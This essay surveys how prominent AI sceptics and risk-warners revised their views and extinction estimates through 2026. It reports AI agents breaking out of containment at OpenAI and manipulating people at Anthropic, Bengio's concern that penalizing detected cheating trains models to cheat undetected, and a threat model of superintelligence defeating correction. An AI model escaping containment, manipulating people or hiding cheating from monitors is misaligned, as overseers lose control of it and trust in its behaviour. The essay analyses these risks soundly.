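Most questions have no such checker. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs who may or may not have been among the 22, made this point the day after OpenAI's release in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026). He wrote that the system might be a real step toward AGI or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data with "no generality whatsoever", and that OpenAI had disclosed too little about its procedure for him to tell which. The day-long software tasks are some evidence against the second possibility, though programs are also easier to test than most kinds of work.

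Factual questions differ from mathematics checked in Lean because a model without a reference source must rely on its own estimate of whether its answer is correct. In his January 2026 review, Brooks pointed to lawyers and judges who had relied on LLMs that made up precedents and plausible citations for them. His 2023 complaint describes those errors well, though they came from older models than the ones that did the mathematics. He also noted that Google's Gemini now gives real citations with links. Links are a weaker safeguard than Lean, because someone still has to follow them and read the sources.

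Whether all this refutes the sceptics depends partly on what counts as an LLM. The newer systems start with a model that predicts text. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that succeed. The model also writes out long reasoning before it answers and can use tools, such as a search engine or a proof checker. A sceptic could attribute the newer systems' success to these additions and say that text prediction alone was a dead end. But a definition of "LLM" strict enough to save that claim would exclude even the original ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on people's ratings of its answers. LeCun can't easily use this defense, because when he says that LLMs pass the bar exam and write code but will never reach human level, he is talking about the current products, which include these additions.

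The question of AGI is harder to settle. Strickland and Zorpette's phrase "flexible human-level intellect" could describe a system without a body that does outstanding work in mathematics and programming. For LeCun, human-level intelligence includes handling the physical world, and by that standard the Riemann proof barely counts. Fortune's report from Davos mentions another test, under which an AI must come up with important new conjectures as well as prove old ones. People who agree about what the systems did in 2026 could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the sceptics, depending on which test they use.

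In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people. 76% of them thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, so Brooks and LeCun were then in the majority on this question. But the survey came 19 months before OpenAI's mathematics release, and its wording doesn't make clear whether reinforcement learning and tools count as "current AI approaches". It also doesn't support LeCun's other claim, because a researcher can expect AGI to need new methods and still fear it.

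## How have the views of those who warned of catastrophe changed?

### Eliezer Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky's views have changed as little as LeCun's. In spring 2023 he argued in Time magazine that pausing AI development was not enough and that development had to stop. He suggested that enforcing an international treaty might require airstrikes on "rogue datacenters", according to The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It*.

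His reasoning predates GPT-4. In remarks from June 2022, collected by the campaign group ControlAI, he wrote that people must get alignment (making an AI pursue what its makers intend) right on the "first critical try". Engineers normally learn from failures, but once an AI is intelligent enough to kill everyone, a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain why they expect the first try to go wrong. Soares discussed the main points on a podcast, Rutt's *EP 327*. In outline, the argument runs:

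1. Developers grow an LLM rather than write it. Training adjusts a huge number of internal values until the output scores well, and nobody chooses the goals that result.
2. Nobody can reliably read those goals off the values. Researchers can pick out some of what is inside, such as a pattern that stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, but that is a long way from understanding what a system wants.
3. Goals that would be good for people are a narrow target, so training will probably miss it.
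4. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could defeat attempts to correct it afterwards.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls on governments to ban the race to superintelligence. It argues that a ban in one country would not be enough, because who builds the system makes no difference. The book's website says that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would more than justify shutting down the whole field at once, so the case for a ban does not depend on near-certainty. The website also says Hinton was wrong to put Yudkowsky's confidence at 99.999%, a level it calls insane.

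The third step is the easiest to doubt, because today's models mostly behave well, which is surprising if good goals are such a narrow target. In November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Ege Erdil disagreed about how much this good behavior reveals about far more powerful systems (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, instead stress what went wrong that summer. AI agents had been breaking loose inside OpenAI since May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and had soon reached the internet. OpenAI gave its first account at the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that the incident was much worse than the company had implied. In a similar case at Anthropic, agents manipulated people. These events are good evidence that labs can lose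 control of their systems and be slow to explain what happened. But people survived each failure and could study it, so none of them tests the claim that the first failure of an AI above some level of intelligence would kill everyone.

### Nick Bostrom

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a reason not to be reassured by well-behaved models. He raised the possibility that "when dumb, smarter is safe; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". *Existential risk from AI*, an encyclopedia article, describes his example, in which activists call for tighter oversight after a driverless bus swerves into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires on a crowd. As the systems get smarter, the accidents become rarer and the activists look foolish. People conclude that smarter AI is safer, shortly before further gains in intelligence make it more dangerous.

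This warning is coherent, but it makes the theory hard to test, because accidents suggest that AI is dangerous and the theory also predicts an absence of accidents just before disaster.

In an interview titled *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom said that he wrote the book partly to draw attention to the risk and partly to make progress on it. By November 2023 he was worried about too much attention. He said on a podcast that alarm about AI might become "like a big wrecking ball" and lead to a ban lasting a thousand years. He added that it would be "tragic if we never developed advanced artificial intelligence."

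The Daily Beast overstated this change by calling it an about-face. Bostrom still thought that concern about AI was slightly too low, and that a lasting ban was less likely than AI turning against humanity. The article objects that excessive caution has done harm in the past, as when opposition to nuclear power kept fossil-fuel plants running. That is a good reason to consider the harm a ban could do, but it is little evidence of how dangerous AI is.

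Bostrom's later work gives more attention to AI's benefits. *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about how people would live if AI solved their problems. In September 2025 he said that the world seemed to be "on the track towards" AGI, as Al-Sibai (2025) reported in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*. In November 2026 he suggested that advanced AI could eventually raise average life expectancy to between 1,200 and 1,400 years, a theoretical figure reported in IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026).

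Numbers that large can justify very high risks. Suppose a person with 40 years left would live another 1,400 if superintelligence went well and die at once if it went badly. Even with a 90% chance of disaster, building it would give that person an average of 140 years left instead of 40. It would lower their life expectancy only if the risk were above about 97%.

The calculation leaves out future generations, whose loss is much of what makes extinction so bad. It also compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Suppose the risk today is 20%, and ten years of safety work would cut it to 10%. Building now gives an average of 1,120 years of life, while waiting gives 1,270, including the ten-year wait, to anyone who lives through it. So someone who cares only about people alive today could still favor a delay if it made AI much safer and was not too long.

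Bostrom favors a brief slowdown just before superintelligence. On Joe Rogan's podcast in July 2026, he said this could greatly improve safety, though he doubted that competing companies and countries would agree to it voluntarily, according to Shortform's *#2525*. None of these statements gives a probability of disaster or suggests that he now thinks disaster less likely. His view of the remedy has changed. In 2019 he had floated mass surveillance, through a camera-covered necklace, as a way to prevent dangerous AI development, but by 2026 he was talking about when to slow down.

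### Geoffrey Hinton

The scorecard's introduction doesn't mention Hinton or Bengio, so it provides no label for either. Both signed the Statement on AI Risk, so in May 2023 they considered reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Since then they have given, or appeared to give, several different probabilities.

| Date | Who | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Bengio | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None given |
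| June 2024 | Hinton | More than 50% | "The existential threat" | None given |
| By August 2026 | Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction or societal collapse, depending on the report | "The coming decades" in one report |
| September 9, 2026 | Hinton | 10% is not unreasonable | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| October 21, 2026 | Hinton | 1% | AI "will destroy us" | None given |

In June 2024 Hinton had both his own judgment of the risk and a lower number that took account of his colleagues' opinions. He said he didn't use the higher figure "because there's other people think it's less". The drop between the second row and the third therefore may not mean that he became much less worried.

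If he gave his own 50% a weight of one fifth and gave the rest to the 5% median that Grace and colleagues found among AI researchers, the result would be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%. That is inside his later range, so he could have honestly stated both figures on the same day.

It is also unclear which outcome the 10–20% refers to. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity, while *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) describes it as the chance of societal collapse, which many people could survive.

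The September figure came from Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who estimated that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. When the BBC's Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton about the estimate, he replied that 10% didn't seem unreasonable, that nobody knew how to make a sensible estimate, and that it would be silly to say 1%. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, wrongly credits the estimate to Jacob Coxon. 董's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗*, another Chinese article, opens by giving Hinton's own estimate as more than 10%, which is stronger than what he said.

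He did change his timeline, telling the BBC that he had once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or less. The shorter timeline alone raises the near-term risk, since a 15% risk spread evenly over 30 years puts only 5 percentage points in the next ten.

The 1% figure comes from the El País headline for Alpañés (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, which quotes Hinton as saying "I'm not a doomer". Six weeks before it appeared, he had called 1% silly, and eight days before, he had defended his 10–20% estimate in the Guardian. The headline gives no time period or conditions for the 1%, so it is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

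Hinton has also become more specific about remedies. In 2023 he thought a pause was unrealistic. In October 2026 he warned that humanity would be "toast" unless developers made AI that cares about people, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026). That month he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists who want a global body to write rules for containing AI models with hacking skills and to keep a record of failures. Hinton expects countries to cooperate eventually, because none wants AI to replace humanity, but he isn't sure they will in time.

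### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio began to warn publicly about AI running amok in May 2023. According to a Swedish article on Marxistarkiv, he argues that a human-level AI could improve its own abilities and become, in effect, a new and more intelligent species. Humans have exterminated hundreds of other species, mostly by accident, and he fears that humans could be exterminated too. The comparison usefully shows that a more powerful species can be deadly without being hostile. It is weaker as a forecast because no other species had a chance to design humans or test them first.

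He gave his 20% in the same year, and said he had been asking people to convince him not to worry. He said in the Swedish article that trying to build AI systems that are self-interested and able to overpower people should be a crime. By June 2025 he was comparing the current path to "Russian roulette with humanity". Without a newer probability to compare with the 20%, it is impossible to say whether his estimate has risen.

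His claims about existing systems have become much more concrete. In a September 11, 2026 post, which 董 summarizes, he wrote that AI systems already have the hacking skills and persuasiveness to act against human interests in seriously harmful ways. He said recent incidents had shown that they could plan over days or weeks, and he expected the risks to get worse if their long-term planning kept improving.

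Bengio also suspected that the labs' efforts to correct misbehavior were partly hiding it. If developers penalize the cheating they catch, systems can score well either by not cheating or by cheating undetected. The number of known cases then falls whether or not the cheating has stopped. He urged more research on monitoring what AI systems do, what they write while reasoning, and what happens inside their networks.

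Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, agreed that the models were extraordinarily powerful cyberweapons. But he blamed the summer's breakouts on weak containers rather than any drive toward autonomy, an explanation close to LeCun's. The *2026 International AI Safety Report* concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Bengio's post is compatible with that conclusion, since a system can do serious damage without being able to take over.

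### The interviews of late 2025

For a few months it looked as if the people who warned of catastrophe might have to back down. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users were disappointed. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's lead adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

MIT Technology Review then published interviews based on conversations with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, including Hinton and Bengio. Most said they expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year earlier, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which reprints the opening of the article. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish.

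Those who warned of catastrophe were no less concerned. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered the delay minor compared with the change since ChatGPT. Experts had once put AGI many decades away, but most now expected it within a few years to 20 years. She said that even if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, many people should be working on the problem.

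This position is reasonable, but it weakens a common argument for urgent action, because someone who expects AGI in 20 years has more reason to wait for better evidence than someone who expects it in two.

At least one of those interviewed, Kokotajlo, later abandoned his later dates, and by November 2026 he expected superintelligence the following year. He put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, while Erdil put it at around 20%. They agreed that even the lower probability justified serious planning.

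### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building an LLM. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

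Within days, current and former employees of several labs had agreed with him in public, as Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) shows:

- Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave the estimate of more than 10% that Derbyshire put to Hinton, and said that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.
- Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, said that such fears were common among her peers.
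- Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, but that humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current pace.
- Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

Coxon complained that senior people softened their language for the press and expressed fear in private. If he was right, they may have spoken more openly that week without changing their opinions. The replies also came from people who chose to post, so they can't show how common the belief is inside the labs.

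Some people suspected a marketing stunt because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Saying that a company has no plan for controlling its main product would be an odd way to promote the company, although it also draws attention to how powerful the product might become.

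In 2023, Paul Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in the same period. In September 2026, he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

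Two months later Christiano told an interviewer that, without a slowdown, there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. He also thought no single current approach had a better than even chance of letting people control it, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). The 2023 figures applied once powerful AI had arrived, while the one-in-three estimate is about how soon it will. His warnings became more urgent largely because he thought powerful AI might be close, and he may not consider it any more dangerous than before.

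### The objection to the numbers

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, criticized Hinton's estimate on a New York Times podcast on September 23. He called it "not grounded on science" and said, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." He added that such predictions were hurtful and might scare young people away from college. Huang's company profits from rapid AI development, but his objection could still be right.

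Hinton had already conceded to CNN in August that anyone who gives a probability of catastrophe is "really just making a wild guess". There is no past rate to work from because AI has never caused human extinction, and if a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to check it. The guesses also vary enormously. Axios reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the probability at 99.99%, while LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. One person's estimate can also change a lot. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was over 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier.

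Hinton replied to Huang that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. He said nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. The example works because a passenger can refuse without knowing whether the true figure is 5% or 20%. But it assumes that the passenger loses little by staying off the bus. A dying patient might accept a 10% chance of a crash to reach a hospital, and anyone who takes Bostrom's hopes for longer lives seriously will see AI more as that patient sees the bus.

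The lack of a method for estimating the risk is equally a problem for people who say it is negligible. It is also a problem for Hinton, who says that nobody knows how to estimate the risk but that an estimate of 1% would be silly. Bengio's claims about hacking and planning are more defensible because researchers can test AI systems for both.
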